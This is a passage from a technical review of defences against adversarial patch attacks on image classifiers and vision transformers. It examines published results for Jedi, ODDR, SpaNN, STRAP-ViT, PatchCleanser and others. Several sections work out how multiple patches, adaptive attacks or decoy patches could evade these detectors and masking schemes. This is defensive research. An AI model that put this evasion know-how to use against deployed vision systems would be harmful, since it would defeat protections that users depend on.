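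Each percentage appears to come from a single image. A trained classifier normally gives the same answer for the same image, so something must have changed between trials. Khanal and colleagues might have retrained the model, altered the image slightly or counted individual strips, but they don't say which. Without knowing this or the number of trials, readers can't judge how reliable the improvement is.

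The comparison also changes two things at once, because the standard transformer has neither the filter nor the strip vote. Strip voting alone could explain the improvement on the X-ray. A pacemaker occupies a limited part of the chest, so many strips don't include it and are less likely to be classified as showing a mass.

The filter is less likely to have removed the pacemaker. The device is a few centimetres wide, so it would span roughly 20 to 30 pixels in a chest X-ray reduced to 224 pixels, about the width of a 1% patch. A 7-pixel window near its centre would contain only pacemaker.

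The cases also don't test whether the system still finds real disease. A classifier that rarely reports a mass will rarely mistake a pacemaker for one, but it may miss tumours. Khanal and colleagues claim that the filter preserves diagnostic content, yet they report no accuracy on scans with real masses or bleeds. On the MRI, Filtered-ViT was also still wrong more often than right.

These cases are also weak evidence about adversarial patches because, unlike pacemakers, the patches are designed to attract a transformer's attention.

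### Can anyone check the results?

Khanal and colleagues report no error bars and don't say how many validation images they used. If they used all 50,000, the standard error of a score near 50% would be about 0.2 points, and even the 1.4-point lead at 4% would be unlikely to be chance. If they used 1,000, the standard error would be about 1.6 points, and that lead could easily be chance. These standard errors don't include variation between training runs, which might matter, judging by the two fusion tests.

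The attack was also limited, since Khanal and colleagues placed no patches at random positions and report no adaptive attack. A filter that breaks up fine texture could do well against patches made without it in mind but fail against patches designed to get past it.

Khanal and colleagues published the paper on 23 November 2025 in the AAAI Symposium Series, in a track on trustworthy AI for health. Neither the paper nor its publication page links to code, whereas Salman and colleagues released the code for Smoothed-ViT. No independent replication or reply to these questions appears to have followed.

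Khanal and colleagues argue that others can reproduce their results because the experiments ran on a desktop computer with a consumer graphics card. Affordable hardware helps, but another group would also need the strip width, the transformer's size, the filter's settings and the attack's target labels. The quickest check would be to add the filter to the public Smoothed-ViT model and count the votes on the same attacked images with and without it.

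## Can a defence find every patch before removing it?

A defence that locates and then removes patches has to find all of them, because one missed patch may still change the label. Jedi, ODDR and PatchBlock all work this way. Each can flag several regions in an image, but has settings or training that suit images with one patch. SpaNN, a detector designed for several patches, was almost equally accurate with one, two and four patches. But it only detects attacks and doesn't restore the image, and it was built for convolutional networks.

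### How Jedi uses entropy

Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, locate patches by measuring how varied the pixel values are in small windows. Their measure is Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵥ log₂ pᵥ

where pᵥ is the share of pixels in the window that have value v. A window with a single value has entropy 0, and one where 256 values are equally common has entropy 8. In 50×50-pixel crops, the average entropy of adversarial patches was about 30% higher than that of natural images. When Tarchoun and colleagues optimised a patch from a plain starting image, its entropy rose almost to the level of random noise.

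Jedi first computes the entropy at every window position and keeps the windows above a threshold:

μ + (w_tolerance + w_image)·σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of entropy in clean images. The first weight sets how conservative the defence is, and the second adjusts the threshold to the current image. Edges in a natural scene can also exceed the threshold, but they tend to produce scattered windows, which Jedi discards.

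An autoencoder then turns the remaining windows into a mask. This small network, with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, has learned to complete partial patch shapes. Jedi then fills the masked area from its border inwards with weighted averages of nearby pixels outside it. Unlike SMART-VMF, Jedi can therefore replace the middle of a 23-pixel patch if the mask covers it.

On ImageNet, Brown and colleagues' patch reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 74.10% to 39.26%, and Jedi raised it to 64.34%. Smoothed-ViT, a certified defence, scored 40.38% in the same comparison, although Tarchoun and colleagues call direct comparisons between Jedi and certified defences unfair. Their main experiments use Jedi to protect two convolutional models, ResNet-50 and the object detector YOLO. Jedi works on the image alone, so it could run unchanged in front of a transformer, but these results don't show how well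 it would protect one.

Jedi located between 87.2% and 93.5% of patches in three of four tests. In the fourth, with realistic-looking patches in outdoor photographs, it located only 38.8%. The 90% average in the abstract matches the results only if the fourth test is left out.

These rates are less reassuring when an image has several patches. If Jedi found each of four patches independently 87.2% of the time, it would find all four in 58% of images. The scoring rule could also pass a mask that misses a patch, because it requires only that the mask's overlap with the true patch area be more than half of the area the two cover together. A mask that exactly covers three of four equal patches scores 0.75 and passes.

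Jedi's single-patch assumption comes from its autoencoder's training. Tarchoun and colleagues placed a patch on each training image and trained the autoencoder to reconstruct the resulting masks, so a mask with several separate regions may be unlike its training examples. The threshold could also be a problem, because if w_image rises with the image's overall entropy, each added patch makes the others harder to detect.

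### How ODDR finds unusual fragments

*ODDR* (Chattopadhyay, Guesmi and colleagues, 2023) looks for parts of an image that differ from the rest, without assuming that patches have high entropy. It cuts the image into overlapping 20×20-pixel fragments, one every 10 pixels, and treats each as a list of 1,200 colour values.

It then scores the fragments with an isolation forest, a set of 500 random decision trees. Each tree picks one of the 1,200 values at random, splits the fragments at a random threshold, and repeats this within each group. An unusual fragment tends to end up alone after fewer splits. Its score is

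2^(−h/c)

where h is the average number of splits needed to isolate it and c is the number expected for a typical fragment. A typical fragment scores 0.5, and one that needs half as many splits scores 0.71.

ODDR flags the 15–20% of fragments with the highest scores and groups those that overlap. For each large enough group, it places one fixed-size square mask on the highest-scoring fragment. It then removes fine detail from the masked area using singular value decomposition, which writes each colour channel as a sum of simple row-and-column patterns. ODDR keeps only the strongest patterns, which together make up 70–85% of the total strength.

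This step doesn't bring in colours from outside the mask. A patch of straight vertical stripes is a single row-and-column pattern, so the step leaves the patch unchanged if the mask contains nothing else.

ODDR can treat several patches because it doesn't limit the number of groups, but the share of fragments it flags is fixed in advance. A 224×224 image has 441 fragments, of which ODDR flags about 66 to 88. A 23×23 patch away from the edge touches between 16 and 25 fragments, so four touch between 64 and 100. Flagging 66 to 88 fragments is therefore about right for four such patches if no clean fragment scores higher than the ones they touch, but too few to include every fragment touched by six.

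On this grid, flagged fragments from two patches can overlap even if the patches are 28 pixels apart. ODDR would then treat the fragments as one group and place a single mask, which may cover only one of the patches. Identical patches may also be harder to flag, because an isolation forest relies on unusual items being rare. Fragments from four copies of a pattern can resemble each other, and the forest then needs more splits to separate them.

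On a ViT-B/16 with 85.8% clean accuracy, LaVAN patches reduced accuracy to 9.2%, and ODDR restored it to 82.9%. The patch of Brown and colleagues reduced accuracy to 36.7%, and ODDR restored it to 83.1%. ODDR's stated threat model assumes that the attacker replaces one region of the image. The evidence on several patches comes from INRIA, a set of street photographs, some of which contain more than one patch. On this set, ODDR brought YOLO's average precision to 83.21%.

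In these photographs, each patch typically hides the person who carries it, so if the defence misses a patch, the detector misses one person. A classifier gives one label for the whole image, and a single missed patch can make that label wrong. Good results on object detection with several patches therefore don't show that a defence would protect a classifier equally well.

The abstract of *ODDR* (Chattopadhyay, Guesmi and colleagues, ICCV 2025) compares its 79.1% robust accuracy with Jedi's 64.34%, but the first figure is for ResNet-152 and the second is for the smaller ResNet-50. On ResNet-50, ODDR scored 75.6%, so its lead is about 11 points instead of 15.

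### How PatchBlock speeds up the search

*PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) adapts this approach to small devices such as on-board computers in vehicles. It cuts the image into overlapping chunks, 50 pixels wide in the preferred setting, and measures the mutual information between each chunk and its neighbours, which is how much knowing the pixel values in one helps predict those in the other. Chunks that overlap a patch tend to have unusual mutual information values.

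PatchBlock's isolation forest chooses splits that separate the data well instead of splitting at random, which makes it faster. PatchBlock simplifies each flagged chunk by singular value decomposition, keeping 85–90% of the information. The text describes mutual information as central, but the printed algorithm doesn't show where the forest uses it.

PatchBlock flags only 1% of chunks, so it can miss some patches when an image contains several. (The printed formula would flag 99%, but this is presumably a mistake.) The paper doesn't give the spacing between chunks, but with one every 10 pixels, as in ODDR, a 224×224 image has 324 chunks and PatchBlock flags about three. A 50-pixel chunk can't reach two corners of the image, so three chunks would leave at least one of four corner patches untouched. Closer spacing would allow more flagged chunks, but they might all overlap the same conspicuous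 patch.

PatchBlock was also tested on a vision transformer. On a laptop, the patch of Brown and colleagues reduced the transformer's accuracy from 83.85% to 0%, and PatchBlock restored it to 77.90%. Against LaVAN, another patch attack, accuracy with PatchBlock was 73.1% on the laptop, 72.85% on one small device and 83.20% on another. Chattopadhyay and colleagues attribute differences between devices to random samples of 1,000 images, but sampling would rarely cause a ten-point gap, so the 83.20% may be a misprint.

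The only PatchBlock test with several patches used YOLOv4 on CASIA, a set of indoor scenes, and the defence restored average precision to 100%. The test may have been very small. On CASIA, accuracy under attack without the defence was 17.07%, which is 7 out of 41. On INRIA, the scores without and with PatchBlock were 14.28% and 92.86%, which match 2 and 13 out of 14. No PatchBlock experiment tested several patches on a transformer.

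Speed is PatchBlock's clearest advantage. It took 0.317 seconds per image, compared with 0.431 for ODDR and 1.133 for Jedi. On the laptop it took about three times as long as the transformer, a much smaller overhead than strip voting's. It also runs on the main processor while the classifier uses the graphics processor, so the two can work in parallel.

The accuracy comparison is less informative because the attacks were very different in strength. PatchBlock's 68.65% on ResNet-50 is above the listed scores for derandomized smoothing (35.02%) and PatchGuard (30.96%). Those two scores match the results of Tarchoun and colleagues, whose patch left the undefended ResNet-50 at 39.26%. In PatchBlock's own test, the undefended model scored only 3%.

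### Why covering one region at a time fails

Themis assumes a single patch more directly. According to Byrd Victorica and colleagues, it marks the positions with strong activation in the output of a network's first convolutional layer, and a window with enough marked positions becomes a candidate. Themis covers the candidates one at a time and reports an attack if covering any of them changes the network's output.

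If an image has two patches and either alone can cause the wrong label, covering one leaves the label unchanged. Themis then does not flag the image, even if it has found both patches. On ImageNet, its detection accuracy fell from 97.66% with one patch to 63.90% with two and 57.79% with four. Half of the test images were clean, so random guessing would give 50%.

On INRIA, Themis did slightly better with two patches than with one, probably because the two patches were shrunken copies of a single-patch design and hadn't been optimised as a pair. Covering one could therefore be enough to make the person detectable again. In the ImageNet tests, by contrast, the attack optimised the pixels in every region for each image.

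To cover two patches at once, a defence has to try pairs of regions. ViP, a masking defence for transformers, does this with masks that cover two separate regions.

### Why one threshold isn't enough

Many detectors also depend on a cut-off for what counts as suspicious. Suppose the cut-off is 70% of the strongest activation in the image. If one patch has an activation of 10 and another has 6, the detector flags only the first. A cut-off of 50% would flag both, but it might also flag many clean parts of the scene.

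Byrd Victorica and colleagues tested 3,334 ImageNet images, each clean and with one, two and four patches. They counted strong activations (the signal Themis uses) and high-entropy windows (the signal Jedi uses) at different cut-offs. The counts clearly separated clean from attacked images at some cut-offs but overlapped at others. The best cut-off also depends on the dataset and the network, and an attacker who knows it can try to stay below it.

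SpaNN examines how the pattern of activations changes across many thresholds. It sums the channels of the first convolutional layer to get one activation value per position, then applies 20 thresholds, from 0 to 95% of the maximum in steps of five percentage points. At each threshold, it keeps the positions that pass and groups them with DBSCAN, a standard clustering method that finds dense areas without requiring the number of clusters in advance.

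For each threshold, SpaNN records four numbers:

- how many positions pass
- how many clusters they form
- the average distance between points in the same cluster
- how much that distance varies from cluster to cluster

A small neural network converts the resulting 80 numbers into a score between 0 and 1 for the whole image. A second patch may add another cluster, but no step requires there to be only one.

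### How SpaNN performed with one, two and four patches

For classification, Byrd Victorica and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with 32×32-pixel patches, each covering about 2% of a 224×224 image. They trained SpaNN only on clean images and images with a single patch, using 2% of the ImageNet validation set, so the tests with two and four patches also show whether it works on images with more patches than the training images contained. The table gives detection accuracy on ImageNet for attacks that changed the label. NAPGuard is an object detector trained to recognise patches.

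| Patches | SpaNN | Themis | Jedi | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 96.66% | 97.66% | 89.07% | 69.82% |
| Two | 96.64% | 63.90% | 82.98% | 75.84% |
| Four | 97.33% | 57.79% | 80.01% | 88.70% |

SpaNN's lowest classification result for successful attacks, across tests that included the smaller CIFAR-10 images, was 96.64%, with two patches. For object detection, its lowest was 86.13%, with one patch on the Pascal VOC dataset. The total patched area grew with the number of patches in the ImageNet test, which may have made the attacks easier to detect. But on INRIA, where two patches had the same total area as one, SpaNN's accuracy still rose from 90.15% with one patch to 95.08% with two.

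SpaNN also detects patches that fail to change the label, with an accuracy of at least 96.35% on ImageNet. Jedi's accuracy on these patches was around 50%. In this comparison, Jedi raised an alarm only if removing the suspected patch changed the output, which rarely happens when the patch has failed to change the label.

SpaNN's accuracy of 96.64% could still mean many false alarms in practice. If it wrongly flagged 3.36% of clean images and one image in 1,000 contained a patch, there would be about 34 false alarms for each real attack. With a stricter threshold, the detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more patches.

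SpaNN's running time grows with the number of thresholds but not with the number of patches. Ten thresholds gave a good balance between speed and accuracy, with 96.84% accuracy on four patches, counting both successful and failed attacks. At that setting, SpaNN ran faster than Jedi, and its running time was close to that of Themis and NAPGuard. Clean images took slightly longer than attacked ones because their activation is more evenly spread, which slows clustering.

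Byrd Victorica and colleagues also trained a version of SpaNN without patches, using clean images and random numbers in place of attacked examples. With 20 thresholds, its accuracy on ImageNet was 93.78% with one patch and 94.62% with four, so SpaNN doesn't depend entirely on being trained on a similar attack.

### A test against an attacker who knows SpaNN

In their adaptive test, Byrd Victorica and colleagues optimised patches to fool an object detector and lower SpaNN's score at the same time. The attack minimised

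(1 − γ)·L + γ·L_SpaNN

where L is low when the attack succeeds, L_SpaNN is the average detection score, and γ sets how much the attacker cares about avoiding detection. They tried seven values of γ, from 0 to 0.95, and trained five patches for each.

Patches designed with more weight on avoiding detection were harder to detect but less effective, and their effectiveness fell faster than SpaNN's detection rate. Although the same patches weren't designed against Jedi or Themis, they reduced both defences' detection rates well below those the original papers had reported for adaptive attacks.

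The test used only one patch per object, on INRIA, so it doesn't show whether several patches could together evade SpaNN. The search may also have been weak. SpaNN's features depend on which positions pass a threshold, so they change in jumps and their exact gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker needs some approximation to optimise against them, and Byrd Victorica and colleagues don't describe one.

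### What moving SpaNN to a transformer would require

SpaNN needs a detailed activation map. ResNet-50's first layer produces 112×112 positions from a 224×224-pixel image, and a 32×32-pixel patch covers about 256 of them. A standard vision transformer has only 14×14 tile tokens for the same image, so the patch touches between four and nine.

At SpaNN's settings, a 2×2 block of tokens wouldn't count as a cluster. DBSCAN requires at least four points within a distance of 1, and each token in the block has only two neighbours that close, since the diagonal one is 1.4 away. A 1% patch that touches four tiles, or a patch that fills exactly one, could therefore leave no trace in the cluster features. Looser settings would include these patches but also more clean details.

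Applying the transformer's first matrix to overlapping squares might help by giving a finer map. One square every 2 pixels, for example, would give 105×105 positions. A token's entries can be negative and cancel when added, so the length of the vector may be a better measure of activation than their sum. A small convolutional network could also run beside the transformer just for detection. These ideas are untested, and each would require retraining the small classifier, as new datasets and networks already do.

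Some evidence suggests that a transformer's features can reveal patches. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect patches from the features of either a vision transformer or VGG16. The classifiers detected new patches better with the transformer's features, although VGG16's worked better for patches seen in training. However, the patches had been optimised against three convolutional networks and only lowered the transformer's accuracy from 85.10% to 82.68%. Patches designed to attract a transformer's attention could produce very different features.

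Even a transformer version of SpaNN would only detect that an image contains a patch. To restore the label, it would also have to identify which clusters are patches, convert them into a mask and fill in or ignore the masked area. Byrd Victorica and colleagues suggest that their cluster features could help with recovery but leave this to future work. But a transformer doesn't necessarily need a repaired image, and STRAP-ViT works on the transformer's tokens instead.

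## Can a transformer neutralise corrupted tokens instead?

A transformer can weaken corrupted tokens either by altering the suspicious ones before self-attention spreads their content, or by limiting how much attention each token can receive. STRAP-ViT, a defence from March 2026, alters tokens and has a reported accuracy of 73.4% under five patches. This is its only usable result for multiple patches, because the results for two, three and four patches repeat numbers from a different attack. Limits on attention apply to each token separately, so an attacker with sixteen corrupted tokens can recover much of the influence that a single token would lose.

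### How STRAP-ViT scores a token

STRAP-ViT assumes that corrupted tokens have different statistics from clean ones. It first turns the 768 entries of a token into a probability distribution p with a softmax, so that each entry, or channel, gets a positive share and the shares add up to one. It then compares p with a reference distribution q that represents clean tokens. The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

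JSD(p, q) = H(m) − ½H(p) − ½H(q), with m = ½(p + q)

where H is the Shannon entropy that Jedi also uses, here computed over channels instead of pixel values. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no channel in common. The token's score is the square root of the divergence.

To illustrate the calculation, suppose a token has only four channels and the reference is uniform, q = (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), with an entropy of 2 bits.

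| Token's distribution p | H(p) | H(m) | JSD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) | 1.971 | 1.993 | 0.007 | 0.09 |
| (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 1.357 | 1.830 | 0.152 | 0.39 |

Any threshold between 0.09 and 0.39 would flag the second token but not the first. Taking the square root makes the score behave like a distance but doesn't change how the tokens rank.

The score also depends on how large the entries are. Doubling every entry of the second token would turn its distribution into about (0.94, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02), which is further from the reference. This dependence on size should help against many patches, because Yu, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Defending Against Universal Patch Attacks by Restricting Token Attention in Vision Transformers* that patches usually give the early tokens an unusually large norm, or length. But clean details with high contrast may also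 produce long tokens, and an attacker who knows the score can keep the entries moderate.

Several patches can also distort the reference if the defender computes it from the image under attack. Suppose 20% of the tokens have the second distribution in the table, the rest have an even distribution, and q is the average over all tokens. The corrupted tokens' score falls from 0.39 to 0.31, and the clean tokens' score rises from 0 to 0.08. The two groups are still separate in this example, but the gap is much smaller.

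### What happens to the flagged tokens

STRAP-ViT flags every token whose score exceeds a threshold τ. Its developers also set a number K of tokens to transform, between 2 and 8, and describe it as a minimum chosen so that the transformed tokens cover at least half of the patch. The flagged tokens then go through one or more of these operations:

- a projection, which shortens the token until its length is at most r
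- an affine map, Az + b, in which the matrix A shrinks all differences by at least a factor γ < 1
- a softmax with temperature T, which replaces the entries with positive numbers that add up to one

For each flagged token, the defence picks one of the seven possible combinations at random and applies its operations in random order. That gives 15 possible sequences, and a patch must still work after whichever one is chosen. This process requires no training and happens before the tokens enter the first layer, so before any self-attention.

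The defence adds little computation. Scoring takes one pass over 196 × 768 numbers, about 150,000, while ViT-B needs roughly 17 billion multiplications per image. The developers treat the affine map's running time as proportional to the token's length. A full 768×768 matrix would take far longer, so A is presumably simpler, such as a separate factor for each channel.

The projection may be less effective than it seems. A standard vision transformer normalises each token before self-attention by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation, so multiplying a token by a constant has almost no effect on its query, key or value. If the projection limits ordinary Euclidean length, it only multiplies the token by a constant, and the corrupted token passes its content to the other tokens in the first layer as it would without the projection. Shrinking the token matters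 only later, because each layer adds its result to the incoming token and the attacker's content becomes a smaller part of the sum.

The defence picks only the projection one time in seven. With eight flagged tokens, there is a 71% chance that at least one receives only the projection. Measuring length differently, for example by the largest entry, would avoid this problem because the projection would then change the balance between entries.

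### The reported accuracy

STRAP-ViT was tested on ViT-B/16 and on DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for ViT-B/16. GDPA (generative dynamic patch attack) is another single-patch attack.

| Attack | No defence | STRAP-ViT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 80.1% |
| Brown and colleagues, one 40×40 patch | 3.6% | 78.8% |
| Brown and colleagues, one 50×50 patch | 1.2% | 78.3% |
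| LaVAN, one 40×40 patch | 7.4% | 79.2% |
| LaVAN, one 50×50 patch | 0.3% | 78.5% |
| GDPA, one 40×40 patch | 31.9% | 77.2% |
| GDPA, one 50×50 patch | 12.9% | 76.1% |
| RP2, five 25×25 patches | 3.1% | 73.4% |

The undefended scores make these results easier to interpret than those of Filtered-ViT. The five patches cover 6.2% of the image and nearly defeat the plain transformer. STRAP-ViT's accuracy under this attack is 6.7 points below its clean accuracy.

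The developers also report RP2 results for two, three and four patches, but these can't be right. The row for two 40×40 patches is identical to the row for one 40×40 GDPA patch, and the rows for three and four patches repeat those for single GDPA patches of 45×45 and 50×50 pixels. All 24 numbers match, including accuracy with and without the defence on Caltech-101, a smaller set of object photographs. Two different attacks wouldn't produce the same 24 results, so someone probably copied the rows by mistake. Until the developers publish a corrected table, nobody can tell how accuracy changes from one patch to five.

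Some DINOv2 results also look wrong. Top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true label is among the model's five best guesses, is given as 100.3% under one 45×45 patch, which is impossible. The printed gain of 81.8 points over the undefended model matches that figure, so the error came before the gain was calculated. Against LaVAN's 40×40 patch, the defended model has a top-5 accuracy of 98.3%, higher than its 97.3% on clean images. STRAP-ViT also reportedly raises DINOv2's clean accuracy from 83.8% to 86.0%, which is surprising for a step that discards information.

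In the developers' tests, one 50×50 LaVAN patch reduced the undefended model's accuracy to 0.3%, while five RP2 patches, with more total area, reduced it to 3.1%. These results don't support the developers' claim that several distributed patches are the strongest form of attack. However, the attacks also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of layout.

STRAP-ViT's comparison with other defences is also uneven. It compares its own 78.8% under one attack with 41.7% for the certified defence ECViT, which is Chen and colleagues' certified accuracy for 2% patches. It gives 74.3% for ODDR. ODDR's own paper reports 83.1%, but on a ViT-B/16 with higher clean accuracy and under a much weaker version of the same attack. STRAP-ViT may still be better than ODDR, but these figures can't establish that.

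### Does it transform enough tokens?

Four tokens come from 1,024 pixels of the image, which can cover at most 64% of one 40×40 patch or 32% of two. The following table applies the same calculation to each RP2 setting, using the K that the developers list and the patch position on the tile grid that most favours the defence.

| Patches | K | Corrupted tokens, at least | Patched area that K tokens can cover, at most |
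|---|---|---|---|
| Two of 40×40 | 4 | 18 | 32% |
| Three of 35×35 | 4 | 27 | 28% |
| Four of 30×30 | 8 | 16 | 53% |
| Five of 25×25 | 8 | 20 | 55% |

If STRAP-ViT transforms exactly K tokens, it can't meet its target of half the patched area when there are two or three patches. With four or five, it can do so only if the patches line up well with the tiles and no clean token takes one of the eight places. The threshold could flag more than K tokens, which would fit the description of K as a minimum, but the developers also say they use 8 tokens "at the most".

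Even in the five-patch test, transforming eight tokens would leave at least twelve corrupted ones unchanged. The good result suggests that these patches stopped working once part of each was removed. An attacker could train patches to work after partial removal, much as Brown and colleagues trained theirs to work when rotated.

The developers keep K small to protect clean accuracy, but a transformer can probably tolerate a larger K. Gu and colleagues applied severe ordinary corruptions, such as noise and blur, to randomly chosen tiles of images that DeiT-small had classified correctly. The model then misclassified 1.8% of the images when 32 of the 196 tiles were corrupted, and 7.4% when 96 were. Transforming 32 tokens would therefore reduce clean accuracy only slightly if the transformations did no more harm than these corruptions. The loss could be larger in practice, because the clean tokens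 with the most unusual scores may belong to the main object.

STRAP-ViT also tests an adaptive attack, which keeps the patch's divergence below the highest score of any token in the clean image and trains the patch to work through all three transformations. This attack lowered accuracy by up to 15 points from the clean baseline, to about 65%. The ordinary version of the 40×40 patch lowered it by 1.7 points.

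The attack could probably have been stronger. If the defence transforms the four highest-scoring tokens, a corrupted token scoring just below the clean maximum is still likely to be among them. A better attack would keep the corrupted tokens below the fourth-highest clean score, or use some patches only to fill the four places.

### Smoothing the attention

A defence that limits every token doesn't have to decide which ones are corrupted. Gu and colleagues do this by dividing all attention scores by a temperature T before the softmax:

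αᵢⱼ = exp(Zᵢⱼ/T) / Σₖ exp(Zᵢₖ/T), with T > 1

Here Zᵢⱼ is token i's attention score for token j. At T = 2, a corrupted token's lead of 5.3 shrinks to 2.65, and its share of attention falls from 50% to 6.7%.

Several corrupted tokens can overcome this together. If sixteen corrupted tokens each lead by 5.3, together they still receive 56% of the attention at T = 2. The next table gives the lead that each corrupted token needs for the group to receive half of the attention.

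| Corrupted tokens | No smoothing | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 10.6 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| 16 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| 36 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

An attacker needs a smaller lead with sixteen corrupted tokens under smoothing than with one corrupted token without it. Four 1% patches in the corners corrupt sixteen tokens, so going from one aligned tile to four such patches more than cancels the protection. A large enough lead can also overcome smoothing at any fixed temperature.

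Gu and colleagues report that smoothing made DeiT and LeViT, a hybrid of a transformer and a convolutional network, more robust and rarely lowered clean accuracy. Swin gained very little, which makes sense because its local attention already limits which other tokens one token can affect. They argue that smoothing always brings the attacked tokens closer to their clean values, but they assume that one corrupted token already receives nearly all of the attention.

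Smoothing can fail when the corrupted token draws little attention. A token that scores 2 below the others gets 0.07% of the attention without smoothing and 0.19% at T = 2. Smoothing therefore gives more influence to such a patch if it works through misleading values. Lovisotto and colleagues found that ordinary gradient attacks mainly change the values, so these patches aren't unusual.

More recent support for spreading attention comes from *PatchGuard* (2025), a transformer for finding anomalies in images that shares its name with the older certified defence. The paper sorted brain scans into five groups by how many tokens each token attends to in the last layer, and groups with more widely spread attention were less vulnerable to attack. This is a correlation, and the images may differ in other ways too. *PatchGuard* also argues that sparse attention is easier to attack and compares it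 to the small receptive fields of convolutional networks. Yet convolutional networks resisted patches better than standard transformers, so it may matter more whether a corrupted token can affect the rest of the image than how many tokens each one attends to.

### Capping each token's share

Yu and colleagues restrict the attention matrix to reduce the influence of the patched region. They link the problem to the large norms that patches give to early tokens. Normalisation removes the large norm, but a tile with very large values can still outweigh the position vector that the model adds to it, so the attacker's content largely determines the token. On ImageNet, they report better robustness to white-box universal patches, which have to work on many images, and satisfactory accuracy on clean images.

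The simplest restriction of this kind is a cap on every attention weight. With a cap of 2%, about four times what each token would get if attention were spread equally, one corrupted token can contribute at most 2% of what another token receives. Sixteen can contribute up to 32%, and the 36 that four 1% patches can touch when badly aligned with the token grid could contribute up to 72%. A tighter cap would reduce their influence further, but would also stop the model from concentrating on the few tokens that matter most in a clean image.

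The handling of attention above the cap is just as important, because the cap works only if the model drops this excess or gives it to the clean tokens. Suppose sixteen corrupted tokens hold 95% of the attention before capping. The cap cuts their share to 32%, while the clean tokens still have 5%. If the model then rescales the weights to sum to one, the corrupted tokens' share rises back to 86%.

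Capping the influence of individual tokens can't limit a group's total influence unless the defender knows which tokens belong to the group. Since a patch is one connected region, the defender could cap whole neighbourhoods of the image, but four patches in four corners would then each have a separate allowance.

### Taking a median of tokens

Mu and Wagner (2021), in *Defending against Adversarial Patches with Robust Self-Attention*, proposed changing self-attention so that it resists patches. The reason this might work is that ordinary self-attention computes an average. Its output for token i is the vector z that minimises

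Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖z − vⱼ‖²

Squaring the distances gives extreme values a strong influence on the result. Without the square, the result is a weighted vector median, which SMART-VMF computes for pixels. One way to make self-attention robust is therefore to apply the median filter to token values inside the transformer.

The median is better suited to tokens than to pixels. A 7×7 window inside a 23×23 patch contains no clean pixels, whereas an attention layer can use all 197 tokens. Four corner patches corrupt 16 of these tokens, or 8%, so clean tokens are a large majority if all tokens are weighted equally.

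But the weights come from attention scores, which the attacker can influence. Sixteen corrupted tokens, each with a score lead of 2.4, together hold half of the weight, and at that point they can completely determine the median. The median can even be worse than an average. If one corrupted token has 60% of the weight, an average still takes 40% of its content from other tokens, but the median returns only the corrupted value.

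Combining the median with a cap would address this. If each token's weight is capped at 2% and the excess goes to clean tokens, sixteen corrupted tokens hold at most 32% of the weight. The bound for SMART-VMF then puts the median within about 3.8r of the centre of the clean values, where r is the radius of the smallest ball that contains them. This bound is less useful when r is large, which it may be because the tokens of a clean image describe very different things. Thirty-six corrupted tokens could still hold more than half of the weight. Each step of the median calculation would also take about as much computation as the attention average it replaces, in every layer, and a model trained on averages might need retraining. These figures are calculated for one possible design, not measured in an experiment.

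### Decoys

Other defences suppress tokens that receive unusually high attention. This works against attacks that draw attention to a single token, a feature that *Corrupting Attention* (2026) identifies as common to several patch attacks on transformers. But an attacker with two patches can give each one a different task.

Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and Buttazzo (2026), in *Adversarial Decoys*, add a second patch solely to divert the defence from the first, which causes the wrong label. This decoy raises the attention scores of chosen tokens in successive layers until they rank above the others, so the defence suppresses them and leaves the harmful tokens in place. The decoy works with existing attacks because it doesn't depend on how the attacker made the first patch. In tests on ImageNet with several vision transformers, decoys moved high attention scores away from the harmful patch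 and preserved much of the attack's effect.

Decoys exploit the ranking, so they should be less useful against smoothing or a cap, which apply to every token. A decoy may also take attention away from the harmful patch. STRAP-ViT ranks tokens by divergence, not attention, but a fixed K would have the same weakness. A 32×32 decoy aligned with the grid fills four tiles, and if all four score higher than the harmful patch's tokens, a defence with K = 4 selects only the decoy. Making a token look unusual should be easier than making it change the label, although nobody appears to have tested this on STRAP-ViT. Using the threshold alone would avoid the problem, but the harmful patch could still score below it.

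Detectors inside the transformer are also less reliable against several patches. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Defending Patched-based Adversarial Attacks for Vision Transformer*, observed that attention-drawing patches are active in only a few layers, and their defence detects more than 95% of these patches. By the same calculation as for Jedi, it would find all the patches in about 81% of images that contain four.

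*ViTGuard* (2024) checks the whole image instead. It hides part of the input, reconstructs that part with a second network, and compares the attention maps and class tokens of the original and the reconstruction. A large difference signals an attack. If the hidden part contains only one of four patches, the other three may keep the class token close to the value the attacker intended, and the difference could be too small to detect. Hiding parts of the image gives a guarantee only if the defender tries enough positions to ensure that at least one mask covers all the patches.

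## What can be proved by masking the image?

If a defender masks an image at enough positions, one of the masks must cover the patch. Masking defences use this to prove, without first finding the patch, that an attack can't change the label, or can't change it without raising an alarm. The same proof works for several patches, but the number of masked copies to check grows from 666 for one patch to about 67,000 for two and 41 million for four. With two 1% patches anywhere in the image, PatchCleanser reached a certified accuracy of 45.8% on ImageNet.

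### Two rounds of masks

PatchCleanser, the defence by Xiang and colleagues, places a square mask at fixed positions, by default six along each side of the image, or 36 in total. Neighbouring masks overlap so that a patch can't fall between them. If each mask is m pixels wide and the next one starts s pixels further along, some mask will cover any patch up to

m − s + 1

pixels wide. For a 23-pixel patch, the defence uses s = 34 and m = 56, so each mask hides a sixteenth of the image.

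In the first round, the classifier labels all 36 masked copies. If all the labels agree, as they usually do for a clean image, PatchCleanser outputs that label. In a successful attack, most copies may still contain the patch and get the wrong label, so the majority label can't be trusted.

In the second round, PatchCleanser examines each copy whose label differs from the majority. It adds each of the 36 masks to that copy in turn and classifies the results. If the results all match, it outputs the copy's label. If they don't, it discards the copy and moves on to the next. If no copy passes this test, it outputs the majority label.

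### Why the label must be correct

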